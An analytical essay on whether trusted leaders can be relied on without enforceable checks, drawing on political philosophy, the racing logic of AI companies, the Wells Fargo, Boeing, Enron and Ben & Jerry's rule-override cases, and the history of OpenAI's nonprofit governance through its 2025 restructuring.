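Han Fei's remedy was public, impersonal standards for promotion, reward and punishment that even the ruler should follow. But he gave the ruler the final decision on everything and put nobody above him. The ruler has to be clever enough to see through scheming ministers, yet must never trust his own cleverness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an unresolved paradox. A founder with a voting majority and a well-written safety framework is in much the same position as Han Fei's ruler, since the framework lasts only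 as long as the founder chooses to follow it.

In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume repeated a maxim that whoever designs a government should suppose every man to be a knave, with no aim but his own interest. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact," since most people are not knaves. But he thought people behave worse in public life than in private, because the fear of disgrace restrains them less when they act as part of a group. Their own side will praise whatever helps it, and they soon learn to ignore everyone else.

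By this reasoning, the private decency of a company's staff gives little assurance about how the company will act. An engineer who would never endanger a neighbour may help rush out a model if everyone they respect at work thinks the launch is important. Hume also saw a problem with giving one person a fixed amount of power. Kings and ministers differ in ambition and ability, so the same power may be too much for one and too little for another. A board that gives a trusted founder sweeping authority has the same problem when it hires the next chief executive.

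In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison argued that government should not depend on the good character of those who run it. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and since those who govern aren't angels either, the government must also control itself. He relied on rivalry between the branches to make up for "the defect of better motives", so he wanted the people in each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing members of the other branches or setting their pay. He made an exception for choosing judges, partly because a judge with permanent tenure soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

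Madison also considered protecting the public through a ruler who did not depend on it, such as a hereditary or self-appointed one. He called this "a precarious security" because such a ruler might side with the oppressors or turn on everybody. The same objection applies to a company that offers to protect humanity from less careful companies.

### Rules that make knaves

Rules that treat everyone as a knave can weaken people's motivation to behave well, as the economist Bruno Frey argued in his 1997 article *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*. People who do a job partly from conscience may stop bothering if every rule implies that nobody trusts them, an effect economists call crowding out. Rules also affect who applies and who stays. If an AI company searched its safety researchers' bags and paid them a bonus for each approved release, the conscientious ones might leave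 and the people who liked the bonus would stay, making the staff as untrustworthy as the designer of the rules had assumed.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit recommended designing rules first for people inclined to comply, and keeping severe penalties for those who turn out not to be. He thought screening candidates and making people explain their decisions in public should come before threats, since neither insults an honest person much.

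The objection that rules demoralise careful people is stronger against some rules than others. A surgeon doesn't usually become careless because a nurse counts the sponges. Requiring a second signature on a launch from someone who does not profit from it implies that the chief executive is fallible, which is less insulting than implying that they are a crook. The objection also matters less where one dishonest person could do enormous damage. A rule that slightly demoralises a hundred careful people may still be worth having if it stops the one reckless person in charge.

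### Better us than a less careful rival

An executive nobody could bribe might still skip a safety test to beat a less careful rival, and AI companies justify much of what they do under pressure with that argument. William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, defines racing by this kind of justification in *Principles for the AGI Race*. A person is racing if they do something otherwise bad because it raises their chance of winning, and they think the world would benefit enough from their winning instead of a rival to justify the harm.

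Several companies can believe this at once. In a hypothetical case, companies A and B are equally likely to win. Each thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it wins and a 20% chance if the other does. Either can skip some tests, which raises the chance of catastrophe from its own system by one percentage point. If only one company skips them, its chance of winning rises to 60%. The table shows the overall chance of catastrophe as each company sees it, and what it would be if both systems actually carried a 10% risk before any tests were skipped.

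| Who skips the tests | According to A | According to B | If both are equally careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Only A | 14.6% | 16.6% | 10.6% |
| Only B | 16.6% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| Both | 16% | 16% | 11% |

Suppose companies A and B each believe they are the better company. Each thinks the world is safer if it skips the tests, whatever the other does. Both skip them, neither gains an advantage, and by both companies' own estimates the result is worse than if they had both kept testing. This happens even though no one is greedy or dishonest. Better character would help only if it included doubt about being the better company, or a willingness to make a deal with a rival.

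The argument is sound only under fairly demanding conditions. The rival must be close and much more dangerous. With these numbers, A should keep testing unless B's system is more than six points riskier than its own. The rival must not cut corners in response, there must be no workable agreement available, and the winner must use its lead to be careful. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos models, which by Dario Amodei's account used up much of the company's lead, is the kind of conduct that would support the last condition. The company's belief that it is more careful is poor evidence for any of these conditions.

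Saunders uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to show how the conditions can lapse. Many scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat resigned once it became clear that Germany would not build one, but most of his colleagues stayed. Saunders therefore wants anyone in a race to write down in advance what would make them stop, and to keep checking how close the rival is. Otherwise they may keep racing after the rival is no longer a threat.

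Politicians make the argument about countries. Donald Trump called AI very scary but said that "if we don't win, then China wins" (reported in The New York Review of Books). Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that if there are going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots" (quoted in a column republished by DT Next, 2026). A Chinese official could say the same with the countries reversed. In these remarks, neither politician addressed whether an agreement is possible or whether the robots would obey their builders.

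Good intentions can fail even without a race if several groups can each act alone, because the most optimistic group then decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If five careful companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

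*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* (2025), a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a chief executive who tried to shut down an AI company might well lose the job, and that if the company did close, another would carry on. The companies racing to build AI start from nearly the same facts and conclude that they may as well be the ones to build it. The supplement instead argues that governments must stop all of them, under a plan that works even if every company's leader refuses. It also mentions people who said they had founded AI companies because they were frightened of what the head of another might do, which would mean that fear of a rival's character helped start the race.

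### Binding oneself in advance

Saunders thinks his own judgment could fail too. He writes that simply choosing whatever seems best for the world ignores the possibility that "your own thinking is corrupt", whether through bias, loyalty to colleagues or deliberate manipulation by someone else. He prefers principles that would still limit the damage if he were wrong. One is to impose no serious risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits ten times as large as the harms might be enough, but benefits only slightly larger are not, because the estimates could easily be wrong. Another is to involve people without a conflict of interest. He includes those who have worked hard to make a system safe among the people with a conflict, because they too find it difficult to think critically about how it could fail.

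His essay may itself contain a sincere error. He writes that calculations before the first nuclear test suggested beyond reasonable doubt that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. A correction below the essay disputes this, on the grounds that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test.

Saunders's principles came from a discussion at OpenAI about its safety framework. By his account, the first draft didn't say whether the company would release a model in its most dangerous category, "Critical". A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued that the company should commit not to do so unless it first reduced the risk, and he credits OpenAI with adopting that commitment. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule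 the advisory group. Saunders eventually resigned, and he says that many or all of those who had spoken up in that discussion also left later.

This is one former employee's account, but it shows the limits of personal principles. Saunders could use his principles to decide when to leave, which he thinks is the safest choice for someone who can no longer uphold them, but they gave him no power over the next release. A person whose judgement has become corrupt may also misread their principles, or decide that the conditions for stopping have not quite arrived. Saunders seems to recognise this, since he ends up supporting legislation. He also criticises Anthropic for persuading California's legislators to drop a proposed expert body from an AI safety bill, and considers OpenAI's opposition to the bill much worse.

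### A kind master

All these objections concern the chance that a trusted person will do harm. Pettit's theory of freedom gives a reason to object even if that chance is zero. In *Republicanism*, he describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as they like, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls this domination, which means being able to interfere in another person's choices on an arbitrary basis, without having to respect that person's interests or opinions. Although life is much better under a kind master, he dominates the slave as much as a cruel master with the same powers would.

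Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, answer that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a slave whose master is certain never to interfere loses no freedom. Pettit replies that a slave could then become freer by flattering the master into leaving them alone, without escaping the master's power. He finds this absurd. His critics can agree that the slave's position is bad, but for some reason other than a lack of freedom.

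Under Pettit's theory, it would be wrong for even a wise chief executive to decide what risks everyone else must bear without answering to anyone outside the company. Customers can move to another company, but people cannot opt out of the consequences of a catastrophic release, even if they never used the product. Pettit thinks power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it can control and contest its use, for example through elections and courts, which doesn't require giving everyone a veto. Good character cannot give people that control, so it doesn't settle whether the power is legitimate. Someone might still accept some domination in exchange for safety if they were sure that whoever held power was both kind and competent.

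The public argument about AI executives in 2026 often mixes complaints about their character with complaints about their power. The column that DT Next republished spends many paragraphs on executives' personal behaviour before arguing that the technology is in the hands of people "we did not elect and cannot trust". More trustworthy executives would solve the problem of trust, but they would still be unelected. Freese separates the two complaints more clearly. She accepts that the character of a few executives matters when they have so much influence, and says that this is already the problem.

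The column's best argument is a comparison with the early Cold War. If the heads of Lockheed, Boeing and two other arms manufacturers, rather than an elected government, had controlled America's nuclear weapons, few people would have been content to ask only whether the four men were responsible. But the comparison also shows that a great deal depends on one person's character even under democratic control, because the president, though elected, can order a nuclear launch alone.

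## How profit, fear and ambition overrode rules at four companies

Wells Fargo, Boeing, Enron and Ben & Jerry's each had a written rule against what critics later accused them of. Inquiries and lawsuits have since made public memos, minutes and surveys that companies usually keep private. These documents show who knew that a rule was being overridden, what they did about it, and how long it took anyone to stop it.

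### Wells Fargo's sales targets

The ethics code at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, forbade staff to misrepresent sales in order to earn bonuses or reach targets. But the bank gave branch staff sales targets for accounts and credit cards that many could not reach honestly. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by a committee of independent directors, managers spoke of "50/50" plans because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Staff who fell short could lose their jobs, and thousands opened accounts customers had not asked for.

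In 2004 the bank's internal investigators warned that cases of staff "gaming" the targets had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Employees felt they couldn't meet the targets without cheating. The investigators recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the targets, but it kept them for another twelve years.

Wells Fargo did enforce its code, but mostly against branch employees. Bloomberg Law reported in *Wells Fargo Lawyers Were Too Cost Focused, Report Says* (2017) that the bank fired 5,300 employees over about five years. John Stumpf, the chief executive, was reassured that only around 1% of staff lost their jobs this way each year, because he took it to mean that the other 99% were behaving. He could also have concluded that firing about a thousand people a year for the same offence meant something was wrong with the bank's targets.

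The threat of dismissal was also a poor deterrent. A teller who was about to miss the target could keep their job by cheating, and could lose the same job if caught. Unless they were certain to be caught, the expected penalty was smaller than the gain, so only conscience could stop them from cheating.

Wells Fargo's rules eroded because the bank did not enforce them against the people who set the targets. Buerkle notes in *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* that the bank gave division heads wide freedom under the motto "Run it like you own it". Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, defended her sales model against critics, and the legal department focused on the cost of individual cases. In 2015 managers reported 230 dismissals to a board committee, but the directors say they learned the full number only when regulators announced it.

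Complaining inside the bank achieved little and could put an employee's job at risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, later found in a review of its own work that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about gaming. The examiners asked Tolstedt, who said the number was high because the bank encouraged people to complain. The review found no evidence that anyone followed up properly. Also in 2010, the bank dismissed a Los Angeles manager who had reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics hotline. In 2017 the federal agency that handles retaliation cases ordered Wells Fargo to rehire him and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank said it would contest the order.

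Outsiders ended the practice. The Los Angeles Times exposed it in 2013, the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015, and in September 2016 the bank agreed to pay the city and two federal regulators $185 million over as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers may never have authorised (Los Angeles Times, *Wells Fargo sales practices report*). A wider review later raised the count to 3.5 million. The bank had earned about $23 billion the year before, so the penalty was roughly three days' profit, although it paid another $3 billion in 2020. The bank dropped the sales targets within weeks of the first settlement. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that its directors had taken back another $28 million of Stumpf's pay and $47 million of Tolstedt's. Tolstedt later pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

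The directors' report is the best inside account of the Wells Fargo scandal, but the law firm that investigated was also defending the bank's directors in a shareholder lawsuit over it. The report did not disclose this (American Banker, *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look*). I would therefore be wary of its conclusion that managers kept information from the board.

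### Boeing and the fear of delay

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe before it can carry passengers. The agency has never had enough specialists to check everything, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but since 2009 Boeing has picked and managed its own under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Federal regulations require the company to keep conflicting duties and other interference from affecting their work.

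This resembles eroding rules by replacing the people who enforce them, except that the government arranged it openly and for practical reasons. Boeing's authorised representatives knew the aircraft better than any official could, but they also depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

In 2010, Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. Boeing feared losing airlines that had flown its planes for decades, so in 2011 it decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It promised customers that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training for the new version, the 737 MAX. If they did need it, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million for each plane.

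The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Some of the authorised representatives knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. The report also recounts a 2013 meeting where Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training, so they agreed to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that engineers had made the software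 more powerful.

Later that year Boeing surveyed its own representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these results nearly two years before the first crash. The survey does not establish that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS, but the FAA relied on these same people to report breaches.

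The representatives' caution was understandable. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing even against the agency's own specialists. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory near Seattle, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but his superiors kept the line running.

In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and other countries followed. The FAA was among the last regulators to ground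 the plane, and it kept it grounded for 20 months.

Regulators looked closely at pressure inside the ODA programme only after this. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about that pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the agency.

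The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and they blamed more than fear. Their summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Transportation Committee, 2020), begins with "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers". Some of those engineers honestly expected pilots to react within seconds. Even a frank employee could not have reported an error that nobody had noticed, but an independent reviewer with no schedule to meet might have questioned the assumption. In the case of the 2012 simulator session, somebody at Boeing had already noticed the problem, but the information stayed inside the company.

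### Enron's exemption for its finance chief

Staff at Wells Fargo broke their company's code in secret, whereas the directors of Enron, a Texas energy trading company, set aside a company rule in a meeting and had the decision recorded in the minutes.

Enron's code of ethics barred executives from holding a stake in any business that dealt with the company, unless the chairman decided it would not harm Enron. In June 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, asked to run a partnership, LJM, that would buy assets from Enron and make deals to protect it from losses on its investments. Fastow had a duty to get Enron the highest price for what it sold, but his partnership would profit by paying as little as possible. The board approved the arrangement "With Few Questions Asked", according to a heading in the U.S. Senate's 2002 report on the board. It then approved a second, much larger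 partnership in October 1999 and a third in 2000.

The directors had an argument for saying yes. Enron wanted to grow faster than its borrowing allowed, and Fastow told them that a buyer who knew the company could close deals more quickly and cheaply than an outside bank. On paper, they also replaced a simple prohibition with a more flexible system of checks. The chief accounting officer and chief risk officer were to review every transaction, and a board committee was to look over the deals once a year.

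Powers (2002), in *Report of the Special Investigation Committee*, found that Enron's checks on its partnership deals barely worked. Employees had to bargain against partnerships run by their own boss or by colleagues close to him. The two reviewing officers mostly confirmed that a deal had gone through the right steps, without asking whether its price was fair, and the board's annual reviews were brief. Some of the most important deals were not real sales or hedges, because Enron's own shares backed the partnerships' promises. These deals let the company avoid reporting almost $1 billion in losses over about a year.

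In March 2000 Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, complained to the company's president, Jeffrey Skilling, that Fastow's two roles put him in an impossible position. Skilling remembered the conversation as mainly about McMahon's pay. Within weeks McMahon had moved to another job, and Ben Glisan had replaced him as treasurer. Glisan had just invested about $5,800 in a side deal with Fastow, which paid Glisan roughly $1 million within a few months. The waiver had allowed Fastow's conflict of interest, and the change of treasurer removed someone willing to challenge how Fastow used it.

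The directors could have found out what Fastow was earning by insisting on an answer. In October 2000 they asked the board's compensation committee to review it. To avoid starting gossip about Fastow, the committee's chairman, Charles LeMaistre, asked an Enron official for the outside income of all senior officers. He did not get the figures and let the matter drop. A year later, after newspaper stories about the partnerships, two directors telephoned Fastow and asked him, and he told them he had made $45 million. The Powers inquiry, which could not see all the records, put it at $30 million, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

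No internal control stopped the partnerships. They began to fail when the shares and investments behind them lost value, and in October 2001 Enron had to report large losses. Regulators opened an inquiry and lenders lost confidence. The company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December, and Fastow later went to prison.

Enron's directors said that Fastow and others had deceived them, and in part he had. He brought an earlier partnership, Chewco, to a board committee in 1997, and the minutes contain no mention that one of his subordinates had a personal interest in it. The deal broke the code because that interest was concealed. But the directors knew that their finance chief would be on both sides of LJM's deals with Enron, which was the central conflict. Powers joined Enron's board to lead the inquiry, which is a reason to read his report alongside the Senate's harsher account of the directors,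 though the two largely agree about what the board approved.

Every Enron employee had a copy of the company's code, with a message from the chairman, Kenneth Lay, about acting in "a moral and honest manner". The code bound everyone except the person whose breach could sink the company, and the people who decided when that exemption applied had growth plans that depended on it.

### Ben & Jerry's and a mission protected by contract

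A company can waive its own code, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contract. When the consumer goods multinational Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board primary responsibility for the ice cream maker's social mission, in practice its left-wing activism. The independent directors nominated their own successors. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time, who said the arrangement was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The memorandum argues one side of a lawsuit, so its claims about later events are allegations.

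The contract seems to have worked for about twenty years. The directors say they prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients, while Unilever paid the company's charitable foundation more than $68 million. This kind of activism cost the owner little and probably helped sell ice cream.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In response, several American state pension funds sold their shares in its parent company, Unilever, or cut their business with it. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli rights to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, and Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue. Unilever replied that "the deal has already closed" (Fortune, 2022). The two sides settled that December. The ice cream stayed on sale throughout Israel and the West Bank, and Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and make payments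 to several causes. In a separate shareholder case, a judge ruled that Unilever had kept control over whether to carry out the boycott (JTA, *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*).

The independent directors sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of blocking statements that called for a ceasefire in Gaza and criticised Donald Trump. They later accused it of forcing out Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censorship and said Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

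In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as Magnum. Within days, Magnum changed the rules on who could serve on Ben & Jerry's independent board, adding a new code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted past service. Bloomberg Law reported in *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) that six of the eight directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, had gone by late January. The merger agreement barred the owner from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. Magnum argued that it had lawfully amended the bylaws and that the directors no longer met the requirements. The directors said this amounted to removing them.

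On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026), and that the foundation had no such right either. He admitted that the agreement's grant of authority to the board was "in tension with" its limits on the power to sue. He did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever missed.

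| Subject | What the independent directors had | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products and marketing | Power to stop the chief executive changing products, standards, marketing or the use of the trademark | Control of operations, including where the company sold ice cream |
| The chief executive | A right to consultation before the owner replaced him | A veto |
| Their own seats | The right to nominate successors, and protection from removal | Undisputed protection against new eligibility rules, which the court has yet to decide |
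| The foundation | A promise of yearly funding | A way to make the owner keep paying during a dispute |
| The courts | Suits over certain rights of their own | The right to sue for the company when its owner overrode the mission |

The last of these gaps weakened the rest of the contract. If the directors cannot sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, the decision to sue falls to the company itself. The owner chooses the company's chief executive and is unlikely to allow a lawsuit against itself. The owner is also the only shareholder, so no other shareholder can step in. The contract gave the board substantive powers but left out much of what the board would need to enforce them against the owner, the party most likely to override them.

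Five days after the ruling, the company announced three new independent directors and plans to replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, one of the founders, said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive behaviour, of choosing friends for the board, and of directing about $350,000 of the foundation's money to a nonprofit she had founded (News India Times, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*). Her lawyers call this a campaign of intimidation. No court has ruled on the accusations, but letting a board choose its own successors to protect it from capture by an owner also makes it hard for anyone to correct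 the board if it goes wrong.

Ben & Jerry's still takes political positions. It told Food Processing that it had recently campaigned on immigration enforcement and voting rights and had criticised the Trump administration by name (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). The mission may well continue under Magnum, but if Magnum can decide which causes are acceptable, the company's activism depends on Magnum's goodwill, which the contract was supposed to prevent. In late October the founders were exploring a plan to transfer the business to its employees, though Magnum would have to agree and says the brand is not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

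### What ethics codes predict

Four disputes cannot show whether written codes usually work. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of research on how the person, the moral issue and the organisation influence unethical choices at work. Once other features of the organisation were taken into account, having a code of conduct had no detectable relation to how people behaved, but people made fewer unethical choices where the code was more strongly enforced.

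The first result is weaker evidence against codes than it seems, because almost every large company now has one, which leaves researchers few companies without a code to compare. Other pooled research on corporate crime has found some benefit from codes themselves, as well as from enforcement and support from senior managers. The finding on enforcement also has weaknesses. Much of this research asks employees how strictly their employer enforces its code, and people who work for honest managers may report strict enforcement when the managers' honesty is actually preventing misconduct. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later paper, also points out that the finding rests on a limited number of studies.

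That paper reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. Conscientiousness is a personality trait that includes being careful and dutiful, so it is not quite the same as good character. Still, if the result holds up, the effect of enforcement depends partly on the people it applies to, and a company cannot make up for careless hiring just by enforcing its code more strictly.

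CIPD's *Unethical behaviour in the workplace*, a review by the British professional body for human resources, recommends enforcing a code consistently for all employees, especially high performers. Wells Fargo punished thousands of branch workers while it paid the head of the branches tens of millions of dollars. Counting only how often the bank dismissed people for breaking its code would have made its enforcement look strict.

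Learning from scandals also has a selection problem, because investigators write reports about companies that broke their rules, not about companies that followed them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 900 have an ethics code and 100 do not. Over ten years, 2% of those with a code and 5% of those without one have a major scandal, which makes 18 scandals at companies with codes and five at companies without. Somebody who read only the 23 inquiries might conclude that codes are useless, because most of the companies had one, even though scandals were less than half as common at companies with codes.

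The missing cases could also bias the picture in the other direction, because some companies that seem to comply have broken their rules without anyone finding out, as Wells Fargo did for most of the 2000s. A fairer test would pick companies before they come under pressure and follow all of them, including those where nothing newsworthy happens. It would record each time a rule stood in the way of something the company wanted, and whether the company kept the rule. Few companies would give a researcher that access, and those that did would probably have the least to hide.

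## OpenAI and the limits of nonprofit control

OpenAI is close to an ideal case for researchers because it made its main promises before they came under pressure. It wrote them down when it had almost nothing to sell, and lawsuits and regulators have since made public much of what its directors and executives told one another.

### The design

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It had no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

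The charter also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Two companies that each think they are the more careful one need a deal like this to avoid both skipping their tests.

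However, the promise lets OpenAI judge whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to AGI. It also applies only if the rival would reach AGI first, so OpenAI never has to stop competing while it is sure of its lead.

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their money. If an early investor's $10 million stake grew to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that without the cap, the company might chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". In the earlier model of when people break rules, such a cap limits the gain from a breach instead of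 raising the penalty.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and most of the directors held no shares in it. OpenAI also warned investors that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Brockman, who lost that post and resigned from the company the same day. The board said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the removal only minutes before the public did.

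Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. A planned sale of employee shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, also wanted Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

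By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the removal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of three. Of the four, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the next board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required them to do so. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

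### Why the directors could not use their power

The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they could not make the staff work for the next one. OpenAI's value was in its staff, who could leave, its computers, which Microsoft supplied, and its models, which Microsoft had a licence to use. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everybody, employees risked very little by signing the letter.

In Barry Weingast's model, citizens fail to resist a ruler because each fears resisting alone. OpenAI's employees overcame that problem in about a day because they could watch the list of signatures grow and had another employer ready to hire them. But the board they defeated was meant to protect the public. Money was only one of their motives. Many were loyal to Altman or angry about a decision nobody had explained, and it is impossible to know how many would have left.

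The threat also weakened the safety argument for holding out. Since the directors' duty was to humanity, they could in principle have let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever later testified that Toner had told executives this would be consistent with the mission. But if Altman and 700 colleagues had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building the same technology outside the directors' control, for a company with ordinary shareholders and no charter.

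On one reading of these events, the board acted badly. It dismissed a popular chief executive without giving a public example of what he had done, holding a full inquiry or choosing a successor who supported the decision. Sutskever's testimony supports this reading. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but much of the evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved.

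The other reading is that no board could have won against so much money. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. She also gave the examples missing from the original statement, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

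If the directors had published those examples on the Friday, some employees might have hesitated, and Microsoft might have waited before offering everyone a job. So I think the board's mistakes explain much of why it lost so quickly. But many people stood to lose money if the board won, regardless of its mistakes, and a better-prepared board would have faced the same share sale and cloud supplier. A single case can't show whether it would have held out, and no later OpenAI board is known to have tried anything as costly.

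### From capped profits to the 2025 settlement

After Altman's return, investors still faced a cap on their profits and a nonprofit board that could dismiss him again. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and do charitable work but lose control of the company. OpenAI needed money, and some investors wanted the change. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* notes that part of SoftBank's $40 billion investment of April 2025 depended on such a restructuring.

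OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to object to the restructuring. Both officials supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, replied in its *Follow Up* that control was not enough. It argued that the old structure put every commercial interest below the mission, while the new plan would by default create no enforceable duty to put the mission first. In a later statement, OpenAI also promised the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion.

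The deal closed in late October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and alone appoints its directors. The cap on investors' profits is gone. The settlement restored the old priority on safety and security, where directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The critics called it a major loss for the public, though they agreed that the power over safety was worth having.

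The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the terms.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Where it could give way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors while it holds a special class of shares | The Foundation's board may give up those shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission | OpenAI has not published what counts as a safety or security decision |
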